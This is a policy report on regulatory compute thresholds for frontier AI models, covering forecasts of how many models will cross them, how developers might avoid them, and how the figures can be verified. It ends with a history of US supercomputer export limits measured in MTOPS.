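The level also determines how many models officials have to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, the threshold in the Commerce Department's short-lived export rules. They gave each range a 90 percent chance of containing the true number.

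A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast. The researchers first projected the largest training run in each year from the money a company spends on the computing cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. They then used the pattern from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how much less compute other models would use than the largest one. Finally, they projected how many notable models developers would release each year and drew that many at random from the resulting distribution of training compute.

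In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the cluster for that run costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion but lowered the figure because training all the models in the forecast would have taken too much electricity. The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off at $30 billion, and the aggressive scenario assumes that it reaches about $1 trillion.

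| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median forecast for 2028 is 80 models. Interpolating between 2028 and 2030 gives roughly 145 by the end of 2028, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's range. The interpolation also implies that developers would release nearly 80 models above the threshold each year, more than one a week.

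The forecast depends heavily on how compute is spread among developers, which varied from year to year. Using an unusual year instead of the full period can change the count by a factor of two. Epoch AI also counts a model and its further-trained versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model. SB 53 requires a report on each substantially modified model, so developers could have to publish many more reports than the number of models forecast. The forecast could also be too high, because it doesn't account for developers training smaller models to avoid regulation.

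### Counting existing models

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, developers had announced only four of them: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. This growth is consistent with Clark's prediction about how many companies the European threshold would cover.

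The total would have to grow by 38 to 89 percent a year from mid-2025 to reach Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028. It grew much faster than that in the year and a half before mid-2025, so their forecast for 10^25 looks plausible and could be too low.

Epoch AI's forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Its median was about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, but public estimates confirm only a few. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Grok 4 came soon afterwards. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that the conservative scenario may be closer. But companies may have trained models above 10^26 without disclosing the figure or announcing the model.

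Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Most of those nine rest on a known number of parameters and training tokens, or on details of the chips and training time. For several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, but the true figure, 7.9 × 10^24, is below the European threshold. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so an error of average size could move any of them below the threshold. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

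Outsiders who estimate training compute from benchmark scores will also overestimate it for a company that gets unusually good results from its compute. This may be one cause of the overestimates for Claude models that McCandlish described.

Epoch AI's list gives a third estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 operations, besides the two discussed earlier, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27. GPT-4.5 would meet California's definition of a frontier model under the two earlier estimates but not under this one.

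Governments are in a better position than outsiders to count these models. The European Commission, for example, gets developers' own estimates of training compute, so its list of models with systemic risk could be more accurate. The list would still leave out models whose developers wrongly concluded that they didn't have to notify the Commission.

### How quickly developers outgrow a fixed threshold

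If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log *g*.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 18 months and reaches 10^27 after another 18. Epoch AI now estimates the growth rate since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six.

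| Yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | Top of Epoch AI's interval |
| 5-fold | 17 months | Epoch AI's current estimate |
| 4-fold | 20 months | Bottom of Epoch AI's interval |
| 3.6-fold | 22 months | Current growth if training runs stop getting longer |
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold |

The best-known runs fit the estimate well. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, a fivefold increase per year. The public record since then doesn't show the same growth. If it had continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run would now be close to 5 × 10^27 operations. EconoTimes reported that David Sacks put leading models at around 10^27, a fifth of that, so either growth has slowed or the largest runs are secret.

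Growth in training compute may slow, because part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 each year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods become available while the developer waits, and leading developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, the fivefold yearly growth would be divided by 1.4, which gives the 3.6-fold growth in the table. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

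The supply of chips could become the next limit on growth. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the industry as a whole because they use only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Once these companies use a much larger share of the total, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on how fast manufacturers can produce chips. Even at 2.5-fold growth a year, though, the largest runs would go from 10^26 to 10^27 in two and a half years, a short time for a statute to stay current.

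### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A law could instead define its threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing around. But the forecast assumes that compute stays about as concentrated as it has been. Epoch AI projects 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one.

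If the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If another company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the law no longer covers Grok 3, even though Grok 3 hasn't changed. Regulators also have to know the size of the largest run. If it were GPT-4.5's, the threshold could be anywhere from 6 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^26, depending on which of the three estimates above they used.

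Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. That works well for research, but as a regulatory threshold it has a different problem, because a developer can't know before training whether five larger models will appear first. A regulator could solve most of these problems by collecting compute figures confidentially, publishing one number each year and applying it only to training runs that start afterwards. Developers would then know the threshold for a run before starting it, and it wouldn't change during the run.

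### Thresholds that officials revise

The laws described so far use fixed numbers and leave revision to officials or legislators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as one that should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, it will grow 25-fold in the two years that the FRONTIER Act would allow between reviews. US officials had to revise their export limits on supercomputers repeatedly for much the same reason.

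Who revises the definition affects how quickly it can change. California's *SB 1047* would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly changes. SB 53 relies on the legislature instead, which gives elected politicians control over who has to comply but causes delays that the European Commission can mostly avoid.

A requirement to keep a compute threshold up to date doesn't settle whether it should rise or fall. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains SB 53's yearly review as a safeguard against scope creep, in which cheaper computing brings more developers under the law. On that reading, the threshold should rise. AB 1 would cut it to a tenth of its current level, and Anthropic's support for 10^25 in federal law has started the same argument in Washington.

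### Whether to raise or lower the number

If officials revise a law's threshold of 10^26 operations after two years, the right new number depends on what they want to keep constant.

| What officials keep constant | Assumed yearly change | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest training runs | Runs grow 5-fold | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Cost of reaching the threshold | Each dollar buys 49 percent more | 2.2 × 10^26 |
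| Capability of a model at the threshold | Compute needed falls 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The highest figure is 900 times the lowest. More data on growth rates would make each row more accurate, but choosing between the rows depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is more capable than any before it or because it has reached a particular level of ability.

The threshold should rise if the worry is about abilities nobody has anticipated, because these are most likely in models that go beyond existing ones. A model that merely matches what thousands of people have used for two years is unlikely to produce many surprises. For the risk that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, since the guidance remains just as useful when better models exist. Hacking is somewhere in between. Defenders can use the newest models to fix the flaws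 that older ones can find, so an old model becomes less dangerous over time, but only where people install the fixes.

Lowering the threshold over time soon becomes impractical because it covers too many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, and many more developers can afford a run of that size than one of 10^26. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of studies for the EU's Joint Research Centre, propose regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Because better algorithms make it hard for a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability, they would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,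 Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26.

This approach would keep the Commission's workload manageable, and it suits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. But a model ranked 30th may still be able to help with a weapon, and the Commission would have to designate it individually or rely on some other rule.

Before raising a threshold, officials could test a sample of the models that would no longer be covered. If those models lack the abilities that worried lawmakers, or if defences against those abilities now work, raising the threshold would reduce safety only slightly. If the models are still dangerous, the threshold should stay where it is, even if the most advanced models now use far more compute. Raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably have looked safe in 2025, when the models in that range included Llama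 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. It looks riskier now because the range may include some of Anthropic's leading models.

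## Ways developers can stay below a threshold

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by designing its model to use less compute, by relying on an unclear counting rule or by reporting a false figure. Designing the model this way is legal, even if the developer does it partly to avoid regulation. Relying on an unclear rule may also be legal, but lawmakers can clarify the rule. A clearer rule won't stop false reports, so officials also need a way to check the figures.

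*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" to mean conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Its examples under the EU AI Act include relying on small but capable models that stay below 10^25 operations. But another company might train an identical model because it is cheaper to run. A regulator couldn't tell from the models which company was avoiding the law, so a good definition should give the same result for both.

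### One project in three runs

Suppose a company plans a model called Cedar, with 100 billion parameters, and trains it in three stages.

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 |

If a law counted each training run separately, Cedar would never cross 10^25. Most developers train in stages, so such a law would also miss many models whose developers weren't trying to avoid it. The EU adds up the compute from all stages, so Cedar crosses the threshold 40 percent of the way through reinforcement learning. Because the company planned all three stages in advance, it would have to notify the European Commission before the first one.

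If an unrelated company carries out the last stage instead, nobody may have to notify the Commission. The company adds 28 percent of the earlier compute, too little to make it a provider under the EU's one-third rule. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the company that takes a model past the threshold to report it, even if that company did only a small part of the training. This would burden the company less than South Korea's draft rule, which would give it all the safety duties.

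Related companies might also stay below a threshold by splitting a model's training between them. Like California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act counts affiliates' revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But SB 53's compute test refers to the compute that "the person" has used. If two subsidiaries of the same corporation each put 6 × 10^25 operations into one model, the total would exceed 10^26 operations, yet each subsidiary could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. A clause that counts compute used by affiliates and contractors as the developer's own would rule out that argument.

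### Four techniques and what to count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can improve a model without a matching increase in the training compute counted toward a threshold. It predates the Commission's guidelines, which close some of the gaps it identifies.

The first technique is to train a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tune it. Biden's order left open how to treat fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it under the order only once it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They calculate from Hoffmann and colleagues' data that 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's loss by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. They wanted to keep ordinary fine-tuning out of the law, since the Hugging Face platform alone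 listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

This exemption would create another gap. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14 percent reaches 1.03 × 10^26, but it would stay below the threshold because the fine-tuning wouldn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using at most 1 percent of its original training compute. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all fine-tuning. A law can count all compute and still protect small developers by specifying who is responsible for a modified model.

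The second technique is to reuse an existing model, usually by distilling a large "teacher" into a smaller "student". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The compute attributed to the student depends heavily on which operations the rule counts. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 40 billion parameters.

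| What the law counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| That, plus generating the text | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Both, plus training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The European Commission's guidelines use the middle rule, so this student would slightly exceed the European threshold. A student trained on less text could stay far below it. The teacher might also escape regulation if its developer never released it. Harned describes a company that keeps a large teacher off the EU market and sells only the student in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, but adds that the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities. However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had made its work on the criteria for such designations a lower priority this year.

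Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first option would cover tiny models that pose little danger. New York's original distillation rule avoided this by applying only above $5 million in compute, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations under the H100 assumptions used earlier. That rule addressed distillation more directly than anything else in the American laws, but the 2026 amendment removed it, as Cooley notes.

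Developers can also combine models without training a new one. Harned cites researchers who linked six openly available models so that each could draw on the others' answers. The combined system beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chatbot replies. A training-compute rule applies to each of the six models separately, so a law would need a test of the whole system to cover the combination.

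The third technique, model expansion, adds new parameters to a trained model and trains the larger version. A legal definition should include the compute used to train the original, as the Commission's guidelines do when a developer reuses or merges existing weights. Even with that compute included, expansion takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25. But better training data also saves compute, and a law that adjusted for every such method would need a reliable estimate of how much each one saves. Lowering the threshold for all models would be simpler.

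The fourth technique is to use more compute to produce each answer, because training-compute thresholds don't count compute used for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using 1,000 times the normal inference compute can have about the same effect as using 100 times the training compute, so they would treat a model trained with 10^24 operations and run this way as if it had been trained with 10^26.

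That conversion varies by task, and customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, so a law would have to specify which level of use counts. The highest level the developer offers is a reasonable choice, because the developer knows it before release. But it wouldn't cover an openly released model, which other people can run for as long as they like.

### Training spread over many sites

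California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same speed and network figures for computing clusters as Biden's order but, as Harned notes, dropped the condition that the chips be in a single data centre. A threshold on total operations doesn't need such a condition, because an operation counts the same wherever a chip performs it.

When a training run is split among cloud companies, its total compute is hard to prove because each company sees only its own part. Yew and colleagues warn that a developer could use decentralised training as an excuse for not knowing the total. Lawmakers could remove that excuse by requiring developers to keep a running total of the compute used for each model. They could also require cloud companies to report large customers' chip-hours to one agency, which would add them up.

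A treaty that banned training would require stronger measures. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments might have to monitor smaller clusters, limit the memory of unmonitored ones or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Such intrusive measures would be hard to justify for a law that only requires reports.

### Checking a reported figure

Ansari concluded in a 2026 study of hardware controls that the EU, the United States under Biden's order and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

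Billing records are the easiest way to check a developer's reported compute. Suppose a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 operations, but its cloud bills show 10 million H100-hours for the project. The chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation, but only 8.9 × 10^24 at 25 percent, which would make the report look accurate. An inspector would therefore also need the utilisation records, and could compare both figures with the model's size and number of training tokens. The Commission already expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

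An honest developer's chips may also perform more operations than the developer declares. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and the Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector would have to subtract the repeated work before accusing anyone of underreporting.

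If a company owns its data centres, an inspector can add up the computing it declares for a given period and compare the total with the most its chips could have done. If the two are close, the chips could not also have carried out a large undeclared training run. The inspector still has to verify what the chips were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could falsely describe training as inference, or parts of one run as unrelated projects.

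Electricity meters provide a rough check on the total. Ten million H100-hours use about 10 gigawatt-hours, but a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software classifiers can do better by analyzing chip and network activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to disguise their work.

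Counters built into the chips could eventually measure compute more directly. H100s already have some, but they are meant for debugging and are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. For now, regulators would have to rely mainly on records, inspections and employees who alert them to false figures.

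### Evidence of bunching

Banks and employers have sometimes clustered just below older legal thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that AI companies will do the same at 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, but gives no data. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun, so this is weak evidence about how companies behave now.

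Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these used considerably fewer. Efficiency is a more likely explanation than avoidance, because models designed to avoid the threshold would sit just below it. Anthropic also supports a federal threshold of 10^25, which could cover many of the same models. Only the figures for each model could confirm this explanation.

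Methods improve so quickly that we can conclude little from a model being just below a threshold. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a capability that takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 within about three months.

More efficient training should reduce compute for models of all sizes, while avoidance should leave few models just above the threshold and many just below it. Suppose developers trained 40 models with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations, and that without the law each would have been equally likely to fall on either side of the 10^25 threshold. A split of 27 to 13 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time, so finding 27 or more below the threshold would be a reason to investigate.

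Public data are too imprecise for this test. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move most of those 40 models across the threshold. A regulator with developers' own figures could run the test more accurately, if developers reported them honestly. It could also compare models trained before and after the law took effect, or companies that sell in the EU with those that don't. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, any cluster of models caused by the law should shift down with the threshold.

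### What a developer gives up

Defenders of compute thresholds point out that a developer who stays below one has to accept a weaker model. How much weaker depends on how far above the threshold the developer would otherwise have gone. For example, a company might plan a run of 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would score 50 percent on Mertens and colleagues' test. By their estimate of the effect of compute, cutting the run to 9 × 10^24 would lower the score to about 36 percent. If the company needed only 1.1 × 10^25 operations to reach 50 percent, cutting the run to 9 × 10^24 would lower the score to about 48 percent.

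The argument is therefore strongest for a company competing to build the best model, which already uses every efficient method it knows and would gain from applying those methods at a larger scale. It is weak for a company that was already close to the threshold or only wants to match last year's models. Staying below the threshold also sacrifices less capability for a student model than its own training compute suggests, because the student benefits from the compute already used to train its teacher.

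Extra inference is expensive for a company with many users. Under the H100 assumptions, training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 saves about $139 million. Suppose, with invented prices, that an answer costs 1 cent from the larger model and $1 from the smaller one using 1,000 times its usual inference compute. The extra inference cost would cancel the training saving after about 140 million answers, which a popular chatbot could reach in days. But an attacker who needs only a few thousand answers to find a serious security flaw could easily afford the few thousand dollars they would cost.

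## What older numerical thresholds show: supercomputers, banks, platforms and pollution

Compute thresholds for AI are too new to show how companies and officials behave around them over ten or twenty years, but older numerical thresholds give some idea. The closest precedent is the series of US limits on supercomputer exports, which also used computing power as a proxy for danger.

### How officials rated a supercomputer

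During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep powerful computers away from the Soviet bloc, where engineers could have used them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, at first controlled about ten named machines instead of setting a numerical threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how manufacturers came to see these unpublished rules as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a definition that anyone could apply, based on a top speed of 160 million floating-point operations per second. That was simply the top speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. In 1991 the two countries settled on a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second),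 a new unit.

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, mainly the number of processors, how quickly each one carried out different kinds of instruction, and the length of the numbers it worked on. They didn't have to run a test program, so the rating didn't depend on software, and one formula covered very different designs. But a computer with a high rating could be bad at a particular job, for instance if it had too little memory or its processors exchanged data slowly. Goodman and colleagues accepted the rating as a rough way to pick out exports that officials should examine closely, much as Heim and Koessler accept training compute.

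### Country tiers and rising limits

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, so that the same computer could need a licence for one buyer and not for another. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, sets out the scheme:

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
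| 3 | 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya | Exports essentially banned |

The limits did not last, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, records the main changes. The table shows the general definition of a supercomputer until 1994 and then the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3.

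| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The figure rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, equivalent to roughly doubling every year. The compute used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, so an AI threshold meant to keep pace would need even larger revisions.

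Tier 2 limits changed just as often. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set one at 33,000 MTOPS in March, and the bureau's October rule of the same name raised it to 45,000.

Ordinary computers were improving at a similar pace. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in Russia. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many home computers would therefore have needed a licence for sale to any buyer in China under the 1996 limits.

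The need for international agreement slowed some revisions. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the supercomputer definition to 2,000 MTOPS, but negotiations with Japan produced only 1,500. Later the United States worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The group agreed to a higher control level in December 2002, and the United States put it into effect a year later, raising its own level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). A treaty on training compute would face the same delays, and training compute changes faster than the computer speeds these rules covered.

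### The notification rule

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in Tier 3 was civilian or military. This was hard in China, where companies often had ties to the armed forces. The rules soon failed in Russia, too, where exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

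Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in Tier 3. The departments involved then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The threshold was therefore only a first filter, and officials decided which sales needed more scrutiny. The law also required the government to check every such computer after delivery.

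The president could raise the notification level, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licensing limit for Tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but because of the wait, the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. Until then, a company selling a 20,000-MTOPS computer in China still had to file a notice, and it needed a licence only if an official objected.

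The delivery checks held up even less well over time. By January 2002 the government had a backlog of about 700, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need controls. The checks could confirm where a computer was, but not what its owner used it for. President Clinton had recommended repealing the 1997 provisions a year earlier, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep them.

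A higher limit can leave officials with fewer licence applications to review, of which they refuse a larger share. In the 1995 fiscal year, before the tiers, the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers and denied one. In 1997 it approved 42 and denied six, raising the refusal rate from about one in 400 to one in eight. GAO cautions that the new rules may not explain the whole change. Officials also lost oversight of some sales, including 77 high-performance computers that companies exported to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997.

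### The Stanford method for choosing a limit

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues. They argued that export controls make sense only if some important military tasks require a powerful computer, a hostile country could make use of one, and governments can keep it out of that country's hands.

These premises produce a range for the limit, starting at the performance of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer track. To judge whether governments could track a computer, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, price and age, how many units its maker had sold, how many dealers handled it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Customers could buy small versions of some computers for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors later without the maker knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular model escaped control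 about two years after its launch, which put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

The top of the range is the least computing power needed for any military task that the government still hopes to prevent. To find it, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer they could use for each task. One group of weapons-design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, including detailed weather forecasting, began at 10,000. The range was therefore roughly 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, and the researchers expected the bottom to rise to meet the top within about two years. They recommended a new review at least once a year.

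They also considered the economic cost. Ideally, officials would set the limit just above the level at which companies sell many computers and just below the level at which many dangerous tasks become possible. The same approach could help with AI thresholds. If regulators found many harmless commercial models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and the first dangerous ones at 5 × 10^25, they could exempt the first group at little risk. But someone has to test the models to find out whether such a gap exists.

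Two of the trends in the study also appear in AI. Better software lowered the computing power a given task needed, while commercial competition raised the power anyone could buy. Designing the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter aircraft, took only a 958-MTOPS computer. As both trends continued, controls could prevent fewer and fewer tasks. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding tasks that were extremely important, that hostile countries would actually pursue, and that a shortage of controllable computers would seriously delay.

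### What the auditors found

GAO criticised the 1995 study for calling computers "uncontrollable" without evidence. The researchers had not estimated what tracking them would cost, and their figures for how many units made a model too common to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American makers without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and their main foreign competitors faced export controls of their own.

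The auditors also found that the administration had raised the limits without a threat analysis. The Stanford researchers were supposed to examine how countries of concern could use the computers, but said the US government had too little information. Officials could not explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to the study they relied on, anything below 4,000 was already beyond control.

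GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of computer export controls "ineffective". The limits applied to single machines, but engineers had learned to link cheap computers into clusters. Using readily available parts, they had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. A facility in India that the United States had blacklisted over weapons concerns was advertising its own cluster design.

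A cluster was not always as useful as a supercomputer with the same rating. Clusters worked well on problems that engineers could divide into parts that needed little communication, but badly on some others, such as, in the mid-1990s, weather prediction. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build. Even so, clusters meant that a limit on individual machines no longer determined how much computing power a country could assemble.

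The 28,000 MTOPS limit came from sales forecasts. The industry expected computers with eight ordinary processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the limit slightly above that rating. In effect, officials judged which computers they could still control and allowed the rest. The law also required the president to report on every significant military use up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 such uses, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report covered only 22.

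Forecasts could also be too high. The administration justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 by saying it expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips to become common. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined that decision, and IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies the auditors surveyed had such a machine. The limits usually lagged behind the market, but this time officials stopped controlling computers that few companies could yet supply.

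### A new measure in 2006

By then the unit was also flawed, because it counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors did in large quantities to handle sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this overstated some ordinary computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The old formula also understated the performance of vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and that mattered more for weapons research.

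The new measure counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers and multiplies the total by a weight:

weighted teraflops = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The United States and its Wassenaar partners set the export-control limit for computers at 0.75 weighted teraflops. The weighting multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. A vector computer therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector computer at 2.5 trillion.

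The new formula worked as a measure of 2006 supercomputers, but it would suit AI badly because it leaves out calculations with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which developers mostly use to train models. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. If developers move to even shorter numbers, though, a plain count of operations may eventually overstate AI training, as MTOPS overstated cheap processors.

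The limit set under the better formula was no better supported. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. They had judged worldwide availability partly from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on information their owners and makers submit. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too fast for anyone to analyse them all.

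The 2006 limit also became outdated. Wassenaar members agreed in 2015 to raise it, and the president sent Congress the required report in June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. A single H100 chip can perform 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is more than 13 times the 2006 limit even at the lower weight.

### Machines and models

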